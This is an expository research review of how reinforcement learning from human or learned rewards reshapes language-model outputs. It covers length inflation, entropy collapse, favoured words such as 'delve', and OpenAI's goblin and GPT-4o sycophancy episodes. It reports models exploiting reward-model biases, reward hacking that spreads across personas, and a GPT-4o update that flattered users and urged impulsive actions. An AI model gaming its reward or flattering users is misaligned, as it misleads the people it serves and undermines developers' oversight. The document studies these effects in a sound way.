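When developers use GRPO with a learned reward model, both the reward and the algorithm can lengthen responses. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way, and the model's average response on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper attributes the growth to the policy exploiting the reward model's length bias, but separating the two causes would require a run that kept the reward model and removed only GRPO's division by length. *Beyond Passing Tests* also names both as plausible causes of verbose code and notes that neither had been studied directly for its effect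 on code quality.

An algorithmic bias of this kind can lengthen the policy's responses even when the reward model has no preference for length, fixed or growing. If experimenters tested the reward model on the same pairs of responses throughout training, it would not favor the longer ones.

### Penalties as a cost of length

Developers can penalize the policy for length, much as natural selection acts against long tails in peacocks. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. In Lande's model, by contrast, natural selection gets stronger as the ornament moves away from its best size.

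In the two-variable model of repeated rounds, where z is the rise in length, the unstable case has ψ = 0.5. A fixed penalty of 0.05 per unit of length halves the net starting preference from 0.1 to 0.05. This also halves the rise after ten rounds, but length still grows without limit unless developers keep raising the penalty, because a fixed penalty does not change the threshold for a runaway. If the penalty instead grows by 0.2 for every unit that z rises, the effective ψ falls to 0.3, below the threshold of 0.4, and length settles at z = 1.

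Length penalties have had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues added one to PPO, training failed on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the penalty reduced the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the responses beat those from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

Park and colleagues had more success with DPO. Their version attributes part of each preference to the difference in length, so the policy learns less from a pair when the preferred answer is longer and more when it is shorter. At similar average lengths, this raised win rates by nearly 20 percentage points on dialogue and 15 on summaries. Their judge, GPT-4, is known to favour long answers, but this bias is unlikely to explain the gain because the average lengths were similar.

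*ODIN* changed the reward model itself. It gave the model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trained their sum to predict the judge's choices. An additional loss term pushed the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, while making the length score follow length as closely as possible. *ODIN* then discarded the length score and optimised the policy for the quality score alone.

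The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar average lengths, GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the resulting policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Some preference for length remained, however. The judges in *ODIN*'s test data had chosen the longer response in 66% of pairs. The reported accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs, and the quality score did so in about 73%. A score can therefore have almost no correlation with length across many prompts and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Some of that preference may be justified, since longer answers can contain more information.

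The relationship between length and reward may also be curved. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits this curve with a small additional model instead of assuming a straight line.

Length-controlled evaluation removes the advantage of longer responses when policies are compared. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, uses a statistical model to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. *ODIN* took a simpler approach and compared only policies with similar average lengths. Neither method changes the reward during training, so they affect the policy only by making developers less likely to choose a version that wins by writing more.

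### Whether the pressure moves to another feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested what else changes when developers penalise long responses. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty increased from 0 to 8 points, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

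Without the penalty, the same training did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that hedging adds words, so a penalty on length selects for confident answers even if the reward model does not score them higher. The covariance theorem is consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, the researchers could apply the same penalty with a reward model whose scores are known not to depend on confidence.

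The model's tendency to give in to users, a form of sycophancy, showed no statistically significant change in the training experiment. An increase might have been expected, because a length penalty could favour responses that endorse a person's behaviour. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

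Corrections to the reward model can go wrong in similar ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra pairs in which the losing response had been rewritten to contain an unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

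*Reward Bias Substitution* also re-examined a published correction that had reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. After the correction, the four most recent of the five reward models favoured shorter responses among those to the same chat prompt, while all five favoured longer responses on maths problems. Optimisation compares responses to the same prompt, so it can still exploit these preferences.

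The paper surveys 30 published works on correcting such biases and finds that none reports enough to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another. It recommends optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model, then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

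## Experiments on entropy collapse and loss of variety

As optimisation promotes the features that the reward favours, it also makes a policy's responses more alike. Researchers usually measure variety by entropy. For a policy that gives response y with probability π(y), this is

H = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

Entropy, H, is zero when the policy always gives the same response and highest when all responses are equally likely. The effective number of responses is e^H, which equals 3 when the policy chooses equally among three responses. A rapid fall in entropy towards zero is called entropy collapse.

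### Three responses over ten rounds

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. One of the three gets a reward 0.1 higher than the other two. Developers train with β = 5 and move the anchor after every round.

| Round | Share of A, if A has the edge | Entropy | Share of C, if C has the edge | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.76 | 15% | 0.97 |
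| 3 | 87% | 0.46 | 33% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.23 | 58% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.03 | 94% | 0.26 |

When the reward favours the most common response, the effective number of responses falls from 2.5 to 1.03. When it favours the rarest, entropy rises for three rounds and falls only after that response has become common. The edge is constant in both cases. If developers kept the original anchor, entropy would stay at its round 1 value.

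### Entropy and accuracy in reasoning models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a formula for such changes. A model gives each option a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a small update,

change in H ≈ −Cov(log π, change in logit).

In the example, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.12 in the first round if A has the edge and rises by 0.07 if C does. The exact changes are a fall of 0.14 and a rise of 0.07. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the change in an option's logit is proportional to its advantage, so entropy falls when the most likely options also earn the most reward. Cui and colleagues found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Their models were already more confident in answers that turned out to be right.

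They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems that a program could check. They used no KL penalty and measured the average entropy per token. Over 2,400 training steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. Accuracy R followed

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted for each model and training set. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 and can't exceed 40%, its value when entropy reaches zero. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the training algorithm did not change the curve.

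Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for reward until it has no entropy left. The fit alone can't establish this, because both quantities change steadily over the same run and would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Experiments that change entropy directly are more informative. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers saw different patterns with different models or data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting evidence, including a study that minimised entropy and still improved performance.

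### Attempts to preserve entropy

PPO and GRPO limit how far one update can move a token's probability, which restricts the growth of rare tokens more than common ones. Both methods stop reinforcing a change once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a fixed range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. A rewarded token at 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 90% never reaches the limit, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%.

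*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one unchanged. Entropy stayed higher, and accuracy on a maths competition rose from 36% to 38%. This was a small part of the system's total gain, from 30% to 50%, but the researchers added their changes one after another, and a different order might have divided the gain differently.

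The higher limit preserves variety in general, but it would also make a rare pet word spread faster if the reward favoured it. At the fastest pace that clipping allows, a token's probability takes 22 rounds of sampling to grow from 1% to 50% with a limit of 1.2, and 16 with a limit of 1.28.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower clipping limit raises entropy, the upper one reduces it, and suitable limits can prevent collapse without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that PPO's clipping bounds the change in entropy and that *DAPO*'s version implicitly preserves entropy.

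Cui and colleagues found that simple entropy bonuses did not work. They instead restricted the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method ignores the updates from a random selection of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the ones with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives the average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

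| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| With a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| With Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| With KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. This supports the view that early entropy collapse reduces accuracy, at least for these models.

Later comparisons give less support to the idea that preserving entropy improves results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with several methods and found that the methods' final rankings did not follow their entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7B model still solved 71.0% of problems on a standard maths test, against 77.2% for the best method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes runs in which low entropy was productive. It also reports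 that Clip-Cov worked at first, but responses eventually became too short.

A policy that has learned the right answer should give it consistently, so low entropy is not always a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, diagnoses premature collapse only when entropy keeps falling while reward plateaus. It then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

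Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes it to variance that accumulates over long runs and degrades the distribution the policy is learning to match.

### Less varied summaries

Researchers had measured a loss of variety under RLHF before reasoning models became common. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human choices. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, before and after PPO.

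After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in their wording and in a measure of sentence meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted one another, did not change meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but to a lesser degree. The reward model's preferences can't fully explain this similarity across posts, because using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries did not reduce variety across posts on the first two measures.

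In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty further reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, although it should have preserved variety by keeping the policy close to a more varied starting model. Kirk and colleagues left the reason to future work. They found no clear loss of variety in initial tests on general instructions, possibly because the measures were designed for short texts.

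### Preference collapse

Optimisation can also eliminate a response that almost half of people prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first response 0.04 higher. A policy that maximises this reward without a penalty will always give the first response.

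With a KL penalty, the result depends on the penalty's coefficient, β, and on the starting policy. If the starting policy gives both responses equally often, the ideal policy matches the 51–49 split at β = 1. At β = 0.01, the value Meta used for its smaller Llama 2 models, it gives the majority's choice 98% of the time, even though the preference is just as weak and the reward model has made no mistake.

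Xiao and colleagues focus on the effect of an uneven starting policy. At β = 1, training multiplies the starting odds by 51/49, so a policy that gives the majority's choice 1% of the time before training still gives it only about 1% of the time afterwards. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the policy practically ignores a minority preference. As this example shows, the policy can also ignore the majority's preference.

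In an experiment that sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2, the model usually assigned one response a far higher probability than the other. Length may partly explain this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to shrink with every token. An opinion can also be likely even when each response expressing it is unlikely, because a policy can word the same opinion in thousands of ways. The pairs may therefore exaggerate how much the starting policy suppresses minority views.

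Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the ideal policy proportional to exp(r) and reproduces the 51–49 split. To avoid rewarding gibberish, they apply the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. With Llama 2, the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. In one setting, however, average response length rose from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256, while entropy was no higher than with the ordinary KL penalty. Developers might want a 51–49 split in recommendations of tea or coffee, but not in answers to a factual question that 49% of people get wrong.

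### No variation, no selection

In Lande's model, the ornament stops changing if its genetic variance runs out, however strongly females prefer it. Persistent female choice should use up this variance, yet females keep choosing in species whose males gather to display, a puzzle biologists call the lek paradox. Mutation may restore the variance, or ornaments may depend on a male's general condition, which so many genes affect that variation persists.

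For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the factor p(1 − p) limits selection in the same way. *DAPO* gives a direct example in which the feature is correctness. If all 16 responses sampled for a problem are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The share of such problems grew during training, so the researchers discarded them and sampled others until each batch contained only problems with mixed results. This raised accuracy by eight percentage points, more than any of their other changes.

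*STARE* (2026) describes how the responses to a prompt become alike as entropy falls, which limits how many training steps are useful. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, only delays the collapse. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that losing variety restricts the gradients available for further training. A policy has no source of new variety comparable to mutation unless developers supply one, for example with new fine-tuning data or a restart from an earlier model.

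Entropy collapse can therefore stop a runaway while the preference behind it is still growing. Wolf and colleagues cited lost entropy as one reason the policies they continued training failed to recover. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that methods which maintain entropy keep a model trainable on later tasks.

### How collapse can lock a feature in

The same loss of variety can make a feature permanent. Suppose 99.9% of responses contain a pet word, but judges have tired of it and now choose the response without it 60% of the time. Very few random pairs differ in the word, so detecting this change at two standard errors takes about 50,000 comparisons, compared with about 200 when half of all responses contain it.

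If the reward model did learn the new preference, four ideal rounds at β = 5 with a moving anchor would bring the word down to 23% of responses. Real training would be much slower, and the word could remain common long after people stopped liking it. With eight responses per prompt, more than 99% of prompts would have the word in every response, so those prompts would give the policy no signal to drop it.

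Developers can restore the contrast by adding responses from an older model or by rewriting some responses without the word. Restarting from the original model restores it automatically, as in the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

A feature that merely accompanies a rewarded quality can also become fixed. If response A in the first example is the only one with the pet word, the word rises to 99.6% along with that response. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene spreads because it lies close to a beneficial one.

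### Why collapse is not evidence of runaway

Entropy collapse can look like a runaway preference because it reinforces itself. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer interfaces, explains that each update samples from a policy that earlier updates have narrowed, so the narrowing compounds. But this feedback comes from the samples and does not require any change in the reward.

In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a program marked the answers by the same standard throughout training, so the feedback coefficient ψ was zero by design, yet entropy still collapsed. *DAPO* also used an automatic check, to avoid the errors of a learned reward model. Such experiments can show that a policy loses variety, but not whether a judge's preference would change in response. Kirk and colleagues used a learned reward model, but they trained it only once.

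*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its responses grew to the maximum length and it stopped giving final answers in the required format. The paper suggests that the failure reinforced itself because once nearly every response was wrong, the rewards no longer differed and training had little to correct the model with. In this explanation, the model did not need to develop a growing preference for long or unfinished responses to stay stuck.

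Entropy collapse and a strengthening preference occur together when the reward is the policy's own probability, as in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. The definition of that reward already shows that there is feedback, since the reward changes with the policy, so the fall in entropy is not additional evidence for it.

A preference can also run away without a noticeable fall in entropy. A response either contains a given word or doesn't, so the word's presence contributes at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the entropy of the whole response. Suppose responses are 300 tokens long and the word goes from appearing in half of them to appearing in all of them. If the rest of the text stays as varied as before, the average entropy per token falls by only about 0.002.

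## Observations of deployed models: goblins, flattery and favoured words

Companies that deploy language models optimise them harder and over more generations than most experimenters can, but they rarely publish how a single feature of a model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has done so for a habit of mentioning goblins and an episode of flattery. Outside researchers have also tracked words such as "delve", which anyone can count in published text.

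### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. The instructions for one choice, "Nerdy", included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". In training, OpenAI used a reward signal designed to encourage that personality.

Staff first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in a check on verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

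Staff and users saw a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Staff then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

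This audit comes close to measuring a reward edge because it compares responses to the same task, though responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI reported how often the edge was positive but not its size, which could have been small. For a rare word, a rise of 175% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and an edge of 0.1 can produce that in one ideal round at β = 10.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. If the personality's users received ordinary responses instead, this alone would have removed about two thirds of the mentions. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had.

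OpenAI added an instruction against creature words to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. The instruction covered goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and appeared twice in the published prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the public could read it before OpenAI explained it.

OpenAI's figures end with GPT-5.5, so they don't show whether models trained without the reward lost the habit. Users have also noticed ChatGPT swearing more often, which TechRadar describes in *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*.

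### From one personality to the rest

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Suppose "goblin" goes from 1% to 2% of Nerdy responses and from 0.01% to 0.02% of the others. Its log-odds rise by about 0.7 in both, as we would expect if training changed one general tendency to use the word. The habit can therefore spread to other responses while remaining far more common in Nerdy ones.

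*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on this kind of spread. The researchers fine-tuned copies of 4 and 8 billion parameter models on responses that always mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each copy, and then tested every copy under all the prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblins spread widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, the goblins appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

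The researchers repeated this with sycophancy, concise reasoning and reward hacking, for 120 fine-tuned models in all. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activations compared with no system prompt. Behaviour spread less from prompts that changed the activations more, with correlations of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training that alters this persona affects behaviour under all of them.

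To test this, they first trained a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained it to mention goblins under the playful prompt. The gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the others shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points. For sycophancy, the gap shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 points. These results make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but every response in the fine-tuning data mentioned goblins, which is a much stronger training signal than a slightly higher reward.

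Developers may be able to confine such habits. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept a reference persona close to its original behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested and preserved the accuracy gains.

### Whether the preference for goblins grew

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often. Some of its outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on these makes it even more likely to do so. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

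This loop works like a moving anchor, so an unchanged reward preference for goblins can make them more common in every generation. The feedback coefficient ψ could have been zero throughout, so the account is consistent with sensory bias.

The reward could have changed if OpenAI had also used these outputs in preference data. Newer models tend to write better responses, so if they also mention more goblins, a retrained reward model could learn to treat goblins as a sign of quality, as happened with the keyword in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI names preference data as a possible route, but reports finding the words only in fine-tuning data. It has not published scores for the same response pairs from the rewards used for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Comparing those scores would show whether the preference grew.

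The further rise in GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question either. That model began training before OpenAI found the cause, so both the old reward and the old outputs may have contributed. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to train a second copy without one of them.

Ordinary usage figures have no control group. People who chose the Nerdy personality may have asked more often about fantasy games, for example, which would explain part of the 78-fold difference. The comparison during training is better evidence because OpenAI controlled whether the model had the Nerdy instructions. But only OpenAI has the data, and it did not publish how common goblins were to begin with.

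The reward also doesn't explain why the model first mentioned goblins. OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture can still supply the vocabulary. The language blog Ace Linguist (2026) points to Tumblr, a social network whose users are fond of the phrase "chaos gremlins". These explanations are compatible, because the training text could have supplied goblins and the reward could have multiplied them, just as mutation supplies new ornaments and female choice makes some of them common.

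Some writers on AI safety see the goblins as confirmation of an older fear, that a system optimised for a proxy for what people want will pursue that proxy even where nobody wants it. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. These writers point out that the goblins spread without any planning by the model, because the reward favoured a surface feature and the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. They add that staff could find this habit by searching for a word, whereas a change in how a model frames ambiguous questions would be much harder to notice.

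The comparison is limited because Bostrom's machine has goals of its own and seeks resources to achieve them, while nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-5.5 wanted goblins. Those who draw the comparison generally accept this and claim only that what the first step of the argument describes has now happened in a real product. Others worry that OpenAI's remedy was superficial and that a more capable system might not let its developers reverse such a mistake. The instruction in Codex was a patch, but OpenAI also addressed the causes it had identified by removing the reward and filtering the data.

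### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's other case began with a deliberate change to the reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" on his blog and welcomed the fuller one that OpenAI published a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

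According to the second post, OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

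Changing the weights given to different reward signals can reverse the direction of optimisation, even if nobody's preferences change. In an invented example, the main signal gives a flattering response a score 0.2 lower than an honest one, while user ratings give it a score 0.5 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering response scores 0.06 lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.08 higher, and by the covariance theorem optimisation will then tend to make flattery more common.

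OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI trusted them over some expert testers who said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But such trials measure thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they share a bias with the new reward, and a model trained to win users' approval should do well in them. Nie and colleagues saw a similar conflict between their reward model and users' engagement.

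By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as grounds for delaying a release.

The episode is good evidence that a new reward can produce a large change in behaviour within one update. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change left out, so we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. It also withdrew the update within days, so there was no next round in which users' approval of flattery could have grown. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators", which is much closer to sensory bias than to Fisher's process.

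Later tests suggest that flattery in OpenAI's models rose and then fell. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how often chatbots show behaviours linked to users' delusions, including affirming the user, attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, and dismissing evidence against them.

| Model | Affirmation | Grand significance | Dismissing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 23.6% | 0.8% |
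| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 45.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.8% | 38.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 22.3% | 1.0% |

OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before this test, so the test presumably used a different version of GPT-4o. If so, the problem extended beyond that update. The figures also show that developers can reverse such a trend, although these models differ in too many ways to count as rounds of one training loop.

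Users still disagree about the result. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, but the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article, said OpenAI was increasingly emphasising a chatbot that contradicts users when it should.

### "Delve" and preference training

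After the release of ChatGPT, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific writing. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had surged between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT also used significantly more than people did.

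These words were rarer in several large collections of text than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so imitation of the training data probably doesn't explain the overuse. Some commentators had suggested that the words came from the raters' variety of English, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety they checked, although the samples were small.

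They then measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted the abstracts. The base version, without fine-tuning or RLHF, predicted ChatGPT's abstracts slightly less well than human ones. The chat version, which had both, predicted ChatGPT's abstracts clearly better. This is consistent with preference training as the cause, but the chat version may have been responding to other features of ChatGPT's style.

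In the first experiment with human judges, 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without the favoured words. When an abstract used "delve" in its opening sentence, participants preferred the alternative about 58% of the time. They showed no significant preference in the other pairs. The researchers suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with AI.

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model by having both continue the same 9,853 abstracts. The tuned version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base version (125 versus 4.3 occurrences per million words). It used "nuanced" 84 times as often, but that figure is based on only one or two occurrences in the base version's text.

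The researchers then had the tuned model write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes. They formed 30 pairs of similar-length abstracts, one with many of the words that tuning had promoted and one with few. They left out abstracts with the best-known AI words, such as "realm". They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, most of them in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire.

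After excluding careless participants, the study had 4,039 choices. People chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, about three standard errors above an even split. That corresponds to a reward edge of 0.096, almost the same as the invented edge of 0.1 for the pet word.

An edge that small is enough to explain the overuse without a feedback loop. A 29-fold increase in a rare word adds about 3.4 to its log-odds. An edge of 0.1 can produce that in one ideal round at β = 34, well below Meta's setting for Llama 2. However, this calculation probably overstates each word's edge, because the abstracts in each pair differed in many words. The two versions of Llama also differed in more than preference training. Juzek and Ward conclude that human feedback is at least partly responsible.

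They suggest that hurried raters might treat certain words as a sign of quality, much as female fish may treat a male's swordlike tail as a sign of his size.

Participants chose the abstract with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison and want more data before drawing conclusions. If Meta's raters also disliked "nuanced", it is surprising that the tuned model used it so much more. People may have tired of the word since the model was trained, or it may have appeared mostly in responses that raters preferred for other reasons.

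### People who adopt a model's words

ψ is positive only if people come to prefer a word after encountering it more often. Published writing can't establish this, because the word may come directly from a language model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors used a model on at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts in 2024. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that words GPT-4.1 overuses have become more common in news articles, while comparable words have not. But journalists may be using models too.

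Unscripted speech is better evidence. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared conversations on 17 science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words. The weighted average frequency of 20 words associated with AI rose by about 23%, while the average for synonyms rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 words became more common and six became less common. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the increase, since language also changes for other reasons.

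Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, went further towards isolating the cause. The current version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes that they classified as unscripted conversation. For each word, they built a comparison series from words that ChatGPT does not favour, combined to match the word's trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its comparison series 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 increased relative to their comparison series.

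They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms the chatbot would use, such as "mug" or "cup". After an unrelated task, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary.

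Because the researchers assigned the words at random, exposure must have caused the shift. A 63% preference corresponds to log-odds of about 0.53, several times the preference that Juzek and Ward measured. Suppose raters respond to exposure just as strongly here, so that a word's edge rises from 0.1 when no response contains it to 0.63 when every response does. With the original anchor and β = 5, a word that starts at 1% settles at 1.71%, only slightly above the 1.64% it would reach if the edge stayed at 0.1. At β = 25, it reaches almost 100% within four rounds, compared with 11% under the fixed edge.

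That supposition may be far too strong. Yakura and colleagues had people choose names for pictures minutes after they had seen the words, whereas raters judge whole responses that differ in much more than one synonym. But language models can influence more than vocabulary. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which writing with a model made people's texts more alike and influenced the views and judgements they expressed.

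### Words that readers learn to recognise

In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. By the last six months of their data, it had fallen to 15% below its comparison series in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample from all categories. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept their gains.

Scientific papers show a similar split. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 terms and found that 30 became less common in 2025. The table gives the share of articles that contain each word.

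| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| nuanced | 0.8% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
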